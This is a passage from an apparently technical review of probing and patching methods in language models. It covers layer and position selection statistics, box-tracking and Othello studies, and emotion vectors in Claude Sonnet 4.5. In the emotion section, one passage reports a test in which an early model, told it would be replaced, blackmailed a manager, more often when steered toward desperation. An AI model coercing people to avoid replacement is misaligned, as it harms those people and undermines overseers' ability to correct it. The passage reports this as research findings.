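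Comparisons between two measurements are especially sensitive to such choices. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a model's activations and tested whether a probe, and the model itself, could locate the disturbance. At one common setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. At the setting selected to suit the model's own answers, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The paper selected settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third, which is good practice, but it acknowledges choosing the common setting after seeing the sweep. A reader who saw only the common setting would conclude that the model can barely report what its activations contain.

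Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked models to write multiple-choice questions and probed the question text for whether the correct answer would be option A, B, C or D. They reported both the best layer's score and the average over all layers, and both were above the baselines. The average is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on picking a layer after seeing the results.

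Other studies make the choice without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compared 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, which means repeatedly training on part of it and scoring on the rest.

### An accurate score does not locate the state

If a researcher chooses a cell on one set of texts and scores it on another, the second score is an unbiased estimate of that cell's accuracy. But the state isn't necessarily "located" there, since another cell might be equally or more accurate.

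Suppose two cells have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82, and we choose the one that scores higher on 200 texts. If their errors are independent, we will choose the worse cell about 30% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, we will still choose it about 13% of the time. If ten neighbouring layers are equally good, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the held-out score will be about the same whichever layer we choose.

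Neuroscientists have a formula for this uncertainty. Davenport, Nichols and Schwartzman (2022), in *Confidence regions for the location of peaks of a smooth random field*, show that for a smooth curve averaged over N recordings, the estimated position of a peak has a standard deviation of approximately

s / (|μ″| √N)

where μ″ is the curvature of the true curve at its peak and s measures how much the slope there varies between recordings. A peak with half the curvature needs four times as many recordings to be located equally precisely. Scores can jump from one token to the next, so the formula does not carry over directly to token positions, but a broad plateau across layers creates the same difficulty.

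*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had still to write. The error fell through the middle of the network and plateaued in the upper third, whereas an earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 most informative. The researchers concluded that the apparent location of this information depends on the setup. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the best layer varied substantially between datasets and models, though it was always an intermediate one.

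Claims about an approximate location can be more reliable than claims about an exact one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) probed the last token for truthfulness in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 100,000 labelled examples. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way up the model. This is good evidence that the best layer for this task lies in that region in this model family, although the region is about 13 layers wide in the largest model.

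Even a choice made on separate validation data can be poor if those data differ from the eventual use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes at those layers performed poorly or near chance on most other tests. For these two probes, the researchers used a different selection rule, which picked layers 22 and 36.

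The position where probes score best may also differ from the one where interventions have the most effect. Tang, Duan and Cai found that the last token of the question usually gave the best probe scores. But when they added a vector to one model's activations to move the correct answer from A to B, the second-last token worked better, changing over 22% of answers at its best setting, compared with 16 to 17% at the last token. They suggest that the last token, often a question mark, varies too little in meaning to give a good steering direction. These steering results are also the best from a sweep of settings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

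Researchers can make a more defensible claim about location by reporting every cell that could plausibly be the best. *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) provides a method that suits probe grids because it allows ties and strong correlations between cells. The researcher splits the test items in two, uses one half to find each cell's strongest rival, and uses the other half to test whether that rival is better. The confidence set contains every cell whose rival is not shown to be better. With enough data, each truly best cell has at least a 95% chance of being included. If the set covers layers 14 to 27, the data do not support a claim that layer 19 in particular is the best. The set describes the probes as trained, however, and a new training sample might change it.

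### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is to fix the position and layer before seeing the data. With one planned cell and 200 test items, 113 correct answers are enough for significance at the 5% level. Luck and Gaspelin prefer this approach when earlier work can guide the choice, but a fixed window can miss a real effect. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes two very similar experiments from the same research programme in which the same brain response peaked about 200 milliseconds apart. A planned token position can also be a poor choice, as the newline was in the temporal preference study.

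Fixing the choice in advance need not lose much accuracy. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), one fixed location inside the network achieved 86% of the gain available from searching every layer and module. Such a location counts as fixed in advance only for models and tasks that researchers did not use to find it.

Registering a test in advance can also expose a mistaken explanation. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed words for properties such as their last letter. In their main runs, putting a question before the word made the last letter easier to read from the word's own tokens in all 16 models, as if the model were preparing to answer. In a follow-up test they had registered in advance, changing the preceding text from "The word" to "In the word" had a similar effect, and the question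 had no measurable additional effect, so they dropped the claim.

When a search is necessary, nested splits keep it separate from the final score. The researcher sets some texts aside in an outer split, trains and compares all the probes on the rest, scores only the winner on the texts set aside, and repeats this with other splits. Acharya and colleagues did something close to this, choosing the layer for each test fold from scores on the other folds. With 12 layers and 800 examples per task, the peak scores were only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the scores from this procedure. They note that their procedure was not fully nested, because the probes used to choose the layer had trained partly on the test fold. Nesting leaves less data for training, and it fails if near-copies of a text fall on both sides of a split. If different splits choose different winners, that is evidence against a precise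 location.

Another approach is to choose the window from the average of all conditions and then test the difference between them. Bowman and colleagues show that this works if researchers pool all the trials before averaging. Suppose the conditions have N₁ and N₂ trials, N in total, each with independent noise of variance σ². The covariance between the pooled average and the difference between conditions is

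(N₁/N)(σ²/N₁) − (N₂/N)(σ²/N₂) = σ²/N − σ²/N = 0

A window is no more likely to show a false difference between conditions when noise raises its pooled average. If researchers instead average each condition separately and then take the mean of the two averages, the covariance between that mean and the difference between conditions is ½(σ²/N₁ − σ²/N₂), which is zero only when the conditions have equal numbers of trials. Pooling does not remove the bias caused by unequal noise in the two conditions.

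The equivalent for probes is to choose a layer without using the labels. Wang and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy at each layer and choose the first lasting peak, so chance errors in the probe's results can't influence the choice. But the layer or token where activations are most distinctive overall may not be where the two classes differ. The rule also needs testing on new data, because Wang and colleagues devised it after simpler rules had performed inconsistently.

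Researchers can also test every cell and correct for the number of tests. Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, did this for 26 electrodes over 800 milliseconds, a total of 5,226 tests. They randomly swapped the condition labels within participants, recorded the most extreme t-score anywhere in the grid, and repeated this many times to get a corrected threshold of 8.73. A single test would have required a t-score beyond 2.36, but many scores exceeded that even before the stimulus appeared.

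For probes, the same method means shuffling the labels, retraining the probe at every cell with the same shuffled labels, and recording the best score. Each shuffle preserves the correlations between cells, so the threshold is no stricter than it needs to be. The labels of related texts may have to be shuffled as a block. Retraining 160 probes a thousand times also takes computing time.

The larger drawback of correcting for many cells is that the test misses more real effects. A Bonferroni correction for 160 cells would require 125 correct answers out of 200 instead of 113. A cell with a true accuracy of 0.60 would pass the corrected test only about 26% of the time, compared with about 86% for a single planned test. Bowman and colleagues found that choosing a window from the pooled average could detect more real effects than a common form of corrected testing, because it doesn't require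 correcting for the whole grid.

Publishing the full map of scores by position and layer lets readers see whether the best score stands alone or has neighbors that score almost as well. The map can also show separate signals that a single peak score would mix. Acharya and colleagues found an early rise in scores that was similar in models of every size, and a later rise that grew with model size. The best layer could come from either rise, so comparing only peak scores could have confused the two. Readers may still focus on the highest score in the map, so it is most useful next to a map made the same way with shuffled labels or an untrained network.

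## When one position stands for the whole context

Researchers often read a single token position, usually the last one before the answer, and draw conclusions about everything the model worked out from the text. The risk of error is greatest when they conclude that a state is absent. For example, Tang and colleagues concluded in their box study, mainly from one position, that language models do not keep a running record of the boxes. They then tested that conclusion in several other ways.

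### The box task and its probes

Each text first describes the contents of seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6. Up to twelve instructions then add, remove or move objects, and the text ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". There are 100 possible objects, each a single token, and a box holds at most three.

Tang and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the running-state hypothesis, the model updates its record of the world with each instruction, so a single vector, such as the one at the last token, should encode the contents of every box. Under the on-demand hypothesis, the model gathers information about one box only when the query mentions that box.

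To decide between them, they read the vector at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code. At each layer they trained three sets of linear probes, with one probe per object in each set:

- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes the object is in, or that it is in none.
- Local probes predict whether the object is in the queried box.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

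Each text leaves out most of the 100 objects, so Tang and colleagues focused on the ones it mentions. For these objects, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the vector contains information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not about which box each one is in. Tang and colleagues took this as evidence for the on-demand hypothesis.

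### How the metric changes the verdict

The contrast between 0.9 and 0.3 is less striking than it looks because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box. If objects were spread evenly over the seven boxes, a local probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time, compared with a chance level of 50% for a coin flip.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures probe scores against the available headroom:

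share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy a predictor could achieve without the computation being tested. With a floor of 0.86 and a ceiling of 1, a local score of 0.89 covers a little over a fifth of the gap between them. With a floor of 0.12, a global score of 0.3 also covers about a fifth. This rough calculation understates the local probes' performance, because their training gave extra weight to the rare "present" cases, which tends to lower accuracy. But it shows that the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

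Recall and precision are more informative here. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of objects the probe reports that are in the box. Tang and colleagues used both in an appendix, where they moved the local probes to earlier positions. They read the vector at the box number in each instruction and tried to predict what that box held at that point in the text.

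| Model and readout position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an instruction | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The box number in an instruction seems almost as good a place to read state as "the" when judged by accuracy, but much worse when judged by recall and precision.

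Precision also needs to be compared with chance. Tang and colleagues describe these figures as aggregated over all objects. A box usually holds one or two of the 100 objects, so guessing at random would give a precision of 1 or 2%, and 13% is several times better. If they had counted only the mentioned objects, 13% would be close to chance. The appendix therefore shows that a box's contents are much harder to read at the earlier positions than at "the", but not that they are absent. Some of the probe's success may come from the object that the same instruction names.

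A metric that overstates performance can also support a false claim that a model represents state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) points out that most of the accuracy in the beaker study by Li, Nye and Andreas came from trivial cases.

### A record that no single vector holds

The running-state hypothesis, as Tang and colleagues test it, claims both that the model updates its record with each instruction and that it holds the whole record in one vector. A model could update its record with each instruction but spread it across several vectors. Suppose that after each instruction, it stores the current contents of the affected box at that box's number. After an instruction to put a ring into Box 1, the vector at "1" would represent the cup and the ring, while the contents of Box 2 would remain at the latest "2". Together these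 vectors would form a complete and current record. At the final "the", the model would need to fetch only the record for the queried box. Global probes would therefore fail at that position and local probes would succeed, as Tang and colleagues found.

The appendix test is the right kind of test for this possibility because it looks for each box's contents at that box's own number. However, Tang and colleagues ran it only on the last layer, since the probes at "the" had done best in the final layers. The best layer at "the" is a poor guide to the best layer elsewhere. The final layers at "the" contain the coming answer because the next token names an object in the box, whereas the token after a box number in an instruction is usually a full stop.

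*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) gives a reason to expect stored information to fade in late layers. A transformer's vectors must both store context for later tokens and predict the next token. When Kim probed the two functions separately, the storing side kept information about the previous token through its final layer, but the predicting side lost it in later layers.

Results from other probes in Tang and colleagues' study also support this. These probes predicted, for each pair of a box and an object, whether the object had never been in the box, was there now, or had been removed. At box numbers and object words, information about the pair in the current phrase was strongest around layers 5 to 10. A record of the box's earlier contents could also have been readable in those layers but not in the last one.

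Tang and colleagues partly filled this gap by retraining the three-way probes at box numbers to predict the status of every pair mentioned so far, instead of only what the current phrase had changed. Accuracy on those pairs fell almost to 0.33, the level of random guessing. This is better evidence against a running record than the last-layer test, but it is not conclusive, because the retrained probes also got worse at the current phrase's own pair, which the earlier probes had read well. The new labels may have made the probes hard to train.

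Information can also disappear from a position while the model still has it. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recover nearby tokens from the vectors of two Llama models. They tested the probes on factual prompts containing names such as "Star Wars". At the last token of these names, the probes' accuracy on both the preceding token and the current one dropped sharply within the early layers. The models completed these prompts correctly, so they still had the information they needed. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the models replace the separate words with a representation of the whole name.

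Tang and colleagues also tried all the other tokens in the query and the full stop after the last instruction, but "the" gave the best results. The full stop is an especially useful check because by then the text has given every instruction but has not yet named a box. They found low global scores in Llama-3.1-70B too. These checks make it unlikely that either model stores the state of the whole world in one linearly readable vector at the end of the text, but they are weaker evidence about records spread over many positions.

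### When the model gets the answer wrong

A low global score might also mean that the model cannot do the task well and so has no accurate record. CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 2 to 29% of the time, depending on how many instructions had affected the box. In the same bare format, Llama-3.1-70B was right 26 to 56% of the time, counting empty boxes. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 91% after one instruction and 57% after seven. However, Tang and colleagues used the bare format for their probes.

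Two facts reduce this worry. The local probes succeeded on the same kind of text, so the models were computing something about the queried box. Another analysis used only texts on which the model had answered correctly. It tested whether the vector at "the" represents the box's earlier contents in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones, as it should if the model applied the instructions one after another. The representation of the earlier contents did not peak in lower layers.

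Still, global probes would be more convincing on a model that reliably solves the task, and such models exist. Drożdż and Heilbron tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on short stories in which up to four objects moved between up to four places. Both models were nearly perfect, while people averaged 75 to 79% on slightly simpler versions.

### Reading many positions together

Giving a probe every position at once can keep it from missing a record spread across positions, but *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows why this creates a new problem. Liu used synthetic stories in which four people walk between six rooms and pick up, carry and drop three objects. Probes that read Qwen2.5-7B's representations only at the final punctuation mark of each sentence identified people's current locations 50.9% of the time.

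Liu then added a component that scores whole sequences of locations. It learns from each sentence's vector whether to change a person's location or carry over the previous one. This raised accuracy to 98.7%. A similar decoder predicted who was holding each object, and a fixed rule combined the two results to locate the objects with 98.1% accuracy.

A decoder that reads many positions can track the state itself, so its high accuracy doesn't show that the model had a nearly perfect record spread across the sentences. Liu ran the same procedure on input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Using only those from the current sentence at each step, it located objects with 98.5% accuracy. These vectors contain nothing about earlier sentences, so the decoder must have done the tracking. Reading only one position, however, can miss a record that exists.

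### Tracing the answer with patching

Interventions avoid part of this dilemma because they measure the effect on the model's own output. In their activation patching, Li, Guo and Andreas copy vectors from the run of a clean text into the run of a corrupted one, which leads to a different answer. They measure the result with the log-probabilities of the two answers:

LD = log p(clean answer) − log p(corrupted answer)

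restoration = (LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, restoration is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the copied vectors fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means they had no effect.

Path patching is more selective. It replaces the output of an attention head (one of several attention units within a layer) only along a chosen route to later parts of the network. Tang and colleagues began with the heads that directly affected the answer, then searched for the heads that supplied those, and continued backwards. Their comparison texts used different objects throughout. In texts with one instruction to add an object, they found four groups of heads, which work in this order:

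1. In early layers, heads at the first mention of a box number attend to the phrase around it and pick up the object's place in the order of objects.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the query attend back to that earlier mention and fetch this place.
3. At the final "the", also in middle layers, heads take the place from the query's box number.
4. In later layers at "the", heads use it to attend to the object word and raise the probability of that word.

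A separate patching experiment confirmed that the middle layers carry an object's place in the order rather than the object itself. Tang and colleagues took the vector at "the" from a text with different objects in a different order and copied it into the original text. The model then named the original object in the place encoded by the copied vector. A probe for object names at "the" could therefore fail in those layers even though the model had already identified which object to retrieve.

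The circuit supports the on-demand hypothesis, since the model binds objects to boxes at early positions and collects them at the query. The circuit covers simple cases, though. Tang and colleagues selected texts for which CodeLlama's first predicted object was correct. That first object was correct 91% of the time, but the model gave the complete contents only about 19% of the time. It tended to name either the original objects or the added one, and rarely both. This is easier to explain with separate bindings than with one updated record of the box.

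### A prediction about removed objects

Removed objects provide more direct evidence against a running record. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object leaves a kind of tag, readable at both the object word and the box number. When they erased the tag at the object word, CodeLlama named the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, even though probes could read the tag more accurately there.

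The tag that matters is therefore attached to the object, not to a particular box. If so, a removal instruction that names the wrong box should still suppress the object. Tang and colleagues tested this with texts that, for example, put a hat in Box 3 and then say to remove it from Box 0, where there is no hat. A model with an accurate running record of Box 3 should still list the object when asked about that box, but CodeLlama omitted it 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. Erasing the tag corrected 66% of these errors in CodeLlama and 59% in Llama-3.1-70B.

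When a text removed an object from one box and later put it in another, CodeLlama wrongly omitted the object in 62% of cases, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%. The tag alone cannot explain the larger model's result, since that model must somehow take account of the order of the instructions. Tang and colleagues traced the circuit in CodeLlama and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, because path patching takes a lot of compute in large models. Their case against a running record is therefore stronger for CodeLlama than for Llama-3.1-70B.

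### Lookbacks, and why patching one place can fail

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a general form of this retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. In a lookback, the model places copies of a reference at two positions. One copy, the address, sits beside stored information called the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later position where the model uses that information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later position.

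Prakash and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer itself (the payload). In the original story, the answer was "coffee" and the other drink was "beer". A second story had the characters in the opposite order and "tea" as its answer. They copied the vector at the final colon from the second story into the first. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied vector evidently specified whether to fetch the first or second drink, and the model fetched that drink from the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself.

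In another experiment, patching too few positions produced a false negative. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues replaced vectors with ones from a story in which the character could see, to test whether the model would then attribute the extra knowledge to that character. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31, and neither patch worked in the layers between those ranges.

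A researcher who tried only these two patches might conclude that the information vanished for several layers. When Prakash and colleagues patched both sets of positions together, the effect appeared after layer 10 and remained stable. They argue that patching one set changed the address or the pointer but not both, so the two no longer matched. A failed patch at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the state.

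Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would favour lookbacks. The question comes after the story, so the model cannot pick out the relevant facts in advance. It therefore makes sense to store facts with an address and retrieve them when a question arrives.

### Othello, where every move depends on the board

Some models compute a full state at every position. The best-known examples play Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs and flip the enemy discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, with one token per move. To continue a game legally, the model has to take account of the whole board after every token. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

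Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported an influential negative result about this model. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%. They concluded that any representation of the board in the model did not have a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reversed that conclusion by changing the labels. Labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent raised linear accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. The player about to move alternates with each token, so the direction that means "black" at one position means "white" at the next. These meanings cancel when a probe is trained on all positions together. The probe can still detect whether a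 square is empty, but it identifies colour only at chance. If half the squares are empty, its accuracy is 75%, close to the original result.

Later checks have mostly strengthened the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended it to seven language models. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the relabelled linear probe with a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and the probe still closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the representation. When they added the corresponding vectors to switch a disc's owner, the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

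Even here, the model does not always depend on a complete board. From about the middle of the game, it increasingly identified the legal moves in a layer before the full board became readable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) similarly reports only a weak causal link between probed board states and predicted moves in the tested models.

### Why permutation models differ from the box models

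Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to predict the arrangement of objects after each of 100 reshufflings, so the training also directly rewarded computing the state at every position.

A probe at one position could still miss the state in these models if it read too low a layer. Each layer ideally doubles the number of reshufflings combined, so after layer 5 the vector at the hundredth position would cover only the last 32. The variant with a shortcut first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which narrows the six possible arrangements of three objects to three. At around the second layer, the state probe gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third, so the model represented part of the state before it represented all of it.

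Tang and colleagues think their results differ because the box texts name the objects. A model can copy "ring" from the text, but the arrangement after several reshufflings appears nowhere in the input. The transformer architecture may also make models less likely to keep a running record of the state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that if each new state depends on the previous one, its representation has to move to a deeper layer with every update, where shallower layers cannot use it.

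How often the training data show the state also seems to matter. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained transformers on records of code that reshuffled objects and displayed the state every one, two, four or eight commands. The transformers rapidly lost the ability to track the arrangement as the displays became less frequent. Ordinary text seldom lists the contents of every container after each event, so training on it rewards a model less for computing them all in advance.

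## Persistent state or state recomputed when needed

A person who gets terrible news is usually still sad when reading a cheerful sentence a minute later, so keeping track of the sadness helps a language model predict that person's words. The model could represent the sadness at every new token, or it could attend back to the news whenever the sadness matters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for both in Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found signs that the model attends back, and nothing that convinced them of a lasting record. However, they relied mainly on vectors averaged over emotional stories, which may be poorly suited to detecting a lasting record.

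### Building the emotion vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself. Each was about a paragraph long and followed a character who felt one of 171 emotions. There were 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

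Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream within each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point they expected the emotion to be apparent. If m(e, l) is the mean of these averages over all stories about emotion e at layer l, the emotion's vector is

v(e, l) = m(e, l) − mean of m(·, l) over all 171 emotions

They also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of the variance. They measured an emotion at a token by projecting the activations there onto that emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model.

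The vectors affect what the model does, whether or not it holds an emotion for long. In one test, an AI agent learns that it will be replaced and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the activations, raised this to 72%.

### Three places to read one conversation

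To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Every prompt ends with "What do you think?" They took readings at the full stop before that question and at the Assistant colon (the last token before the reply), and averaged readings across the first 20 tokens of the reply.

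The readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, explaining 76% of the variance, compared with 0.59 and 35% for the full stop. A researcher who read only the full stop would predict the reply's emotional tone rather poorly.

The closing question is the same in all eight prompts, so it adds no information about how the user feels, but it does indicate that a reply is due. The most natural explanation for the difference is that the model prepares the emotional tone of its reply at the colon, and has done less of this at the full stop, where the user might still continue.

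The colon may predict replies better than the full stop partly because it is right next to the reply, and neighbouring positions often have similar activations. A shift common to all prompts may also contribute. The "loving" reading rose substantially at the colon in all eight scenarios, and if it stayed high in every reply, the colon would be the better predictor even if its activations contained nothing specific to the prompt. Computing a separate correlation for each emotion across prompts would remove this shift, but eight prompts are too few to do it well.

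### Signs that the readings are local

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their vectors as "locally scoped", meaning that a reading reflects the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming phrase rather than a character's lasting mood.

In one example, a user writes that they feel great after taking a painkiller. Changing the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" reading in later layers, even on the user's own words. The user is not terrified, so the reading must reflect the danger.

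Clearer evidence of looking back at earlier tokens comes from 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. At the second mention of a calm friend, which might be only the word "her", the "calm" reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones. The reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. One would expect this if attention retrieves the friend's emotion from the earlier sentence when the model reaches the second mention.

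Another test is harder to interpret. A user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, the "happy" reading differed between versions at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the party description. In late layers, a small difference persisted through the description and became pronounced at the colon after "Assistant". Because the description is identical in both versions, attention must have brought the difference forward from the opening.

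That looks like a weak form of persistence, but local relevance could also explain it. A party means something different in a struggling marriage, so the model may need the earlier sentence to predict what the user will write next. A long aside about something unrelated, such as train times, would be a better test.

The last piece of evidence comes from dialogues in which a human and an AI were each randomly assigned an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues built one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. Each set was much the same whether the human or the AI was speaking, but the two sets were nearly orthogonal to each other, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave very similar vectors, so the model does not seem to have a separate direction for the Assistant's own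 emotions.

This arrangement could hide a persistent state from an ordinary probe. Suppose Alice and Bob are talking, A and B are the strengths of their anger, and p and q are the directions for the present and the other speaker. The activations then contain:

- A·p + B·q while Alice speaks
- B·p + A·q while Bob speaks

The model represents Alice's anger throughout the conversation, but along p while she speaks and along q while Bob speaks. A probe along p therefore measures the anger of whoever is speaking. A probe along p + q measures A + B whoever is speaking, so it detects that someone is angry without showing who. If A and B are independent and vary equally, its readings correlate with Alice's anger at only 1/√2, or about 0.71. No fixed linear combination of p and q can track her anger through the whole conversation. The Othello model posed a similar problem, because the direction that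 meant "black" after one move meant "white" after the next.

It is unclear whether the model keeps Alice's anger in this form. The vectors for the other speaker also seem to contain the current speaker's reaction. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the vector for a frightened conversation partner, the Assistant offered reassurance. Both speakers showed their emotions throughout these dialogues, so we can learn little from the vectors about what happens when the conversation turns to something neutral.

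### The search for a persistent signal

Sofroniew and colleagues next tried to train a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion whether or not it was relevant at that moment. They generated texts in which a preamble describes how a character feels and the character then says or writes something. They used a single linear classifier to identify the character's emotion, out of 15 options, from activations on the character's turns. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

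| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated texts, so the table is only tentative evidence that the model represents an emotion even when the character does not express it. When they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

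The way the texts were made supports that suspicion. In four of the five conditions, a language model that knew the character's true emotion also wrote the words that followed, so those words could contain traces of the emotion. In the fifth, the neutral conversations came from existing dialogues and only the preamble was new. The 39% for that condition is therefore the most informative figure. It is the lowest in the table but almost six times chance, which suggests that some information from the preamble reached the later tokens.

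The preamble states the emotion outright, so the readings might reflect only the emotion word. Running the same dialogues without their preambles would show how much of each score came from the dialogue itself. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model represents the emotion during the turns in between, because the readings came only from the character's own turns.

The test on ordinary documents also has a weakness, because strange top-scoring tokens are common even for vectors that work. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) rebuilt the 171 story-based vectors in Gemma 2 27B and located the single token on which each scored highest in 47,274 documents. For 53% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Among each vector's top 20 documents, 148 contained the emotion word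 itself, but the highest score fell on that word in only nine. The passages around the top-scoring tokens were still mostly about the right emotion, though, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this for their mixed probe.

Sofroniew and colleagues also trained vectors on dialogues in which a character conceals one emotion behind another. They concluded that these vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion, not the concealed emotion itself. The "anger" vector scored high where people said they weren't angry in situations that would anger most people, as a detector of hidden feelings would. But adding the vectors made characters deny the emotion, and had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail.

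They suggest that if a lasting, character-specific emotion does exist, the model may represent it nonlinearly or store it in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can recall it when needed. There is little evidence on whether the representation is nonlinear. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the arrangement of emotions in several models was slightly curved but that linear methods approximated it well. That result concerns how emotions relate to one another, so a model could still record one character's mood nonlinearly.

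Under the second idea, a probe could in principle find the emotion by reading the residual stream at the positions where the model stored it, since keys and values are computed from that stream. The probe would fail only at later positions, because the model had not copied the emotion there.

### Could vectors averaged over stories reveal a lasting state?

Whether the story-based vectors could have detected a persistent state is a matter of argument, as no experiment has tested it directly. Suppose an emotion adds a lasting component c to the activations at every token, and a local component b at the fraction f of tokens where the story expresses the emotion. Ignoring everything the emotions have in common, the average over the story is

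v = c + f·b

Averaging gives more weight to the lasting component, c, because c is present at every token and b is not. If b and c are perpendicular and equally long, and f is 0.8, the reading at a neutral token is 56% of the reading at an emotional one. A lasting signal that strong would have been easy to detect.

If b is five times as long as c, however, the vector points almost entirely along b. The reading at a neutral token is then less than 5% of the reading at an emotional token, and would look like zero on a plot scaled to the strongest readings. A probe along c alone would give the same reading at both tokens. The vectors' apparent locality is therefore evidence against a strong lasting component, but not against a weak one.

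The average could also cancel a lasting state that depends on the character. If the model represents "Marcus is sad" and "Elena is sad" with different vectors, the mean over 1,200 stories about different sad characters will retain little beyond what those vectors share. Removing neutral directions is less likely to have hidden a lasting state, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also held without that step.

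A vector computed only from neutral text would be better suited. Researchers could put the same paragraph about train times after many different emotional openings, average the activations over only that paragraph, and test the resulting vectors on a different neutral paragraph. The average would include no emotional tokens, so b would drop out and only c would remain. The neutral conversations in the mixed probe's training data come close to this design, but Sofroniew and colleagues trained the probe on them together with four other conditions in which local cues were available.

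### What replications have varied

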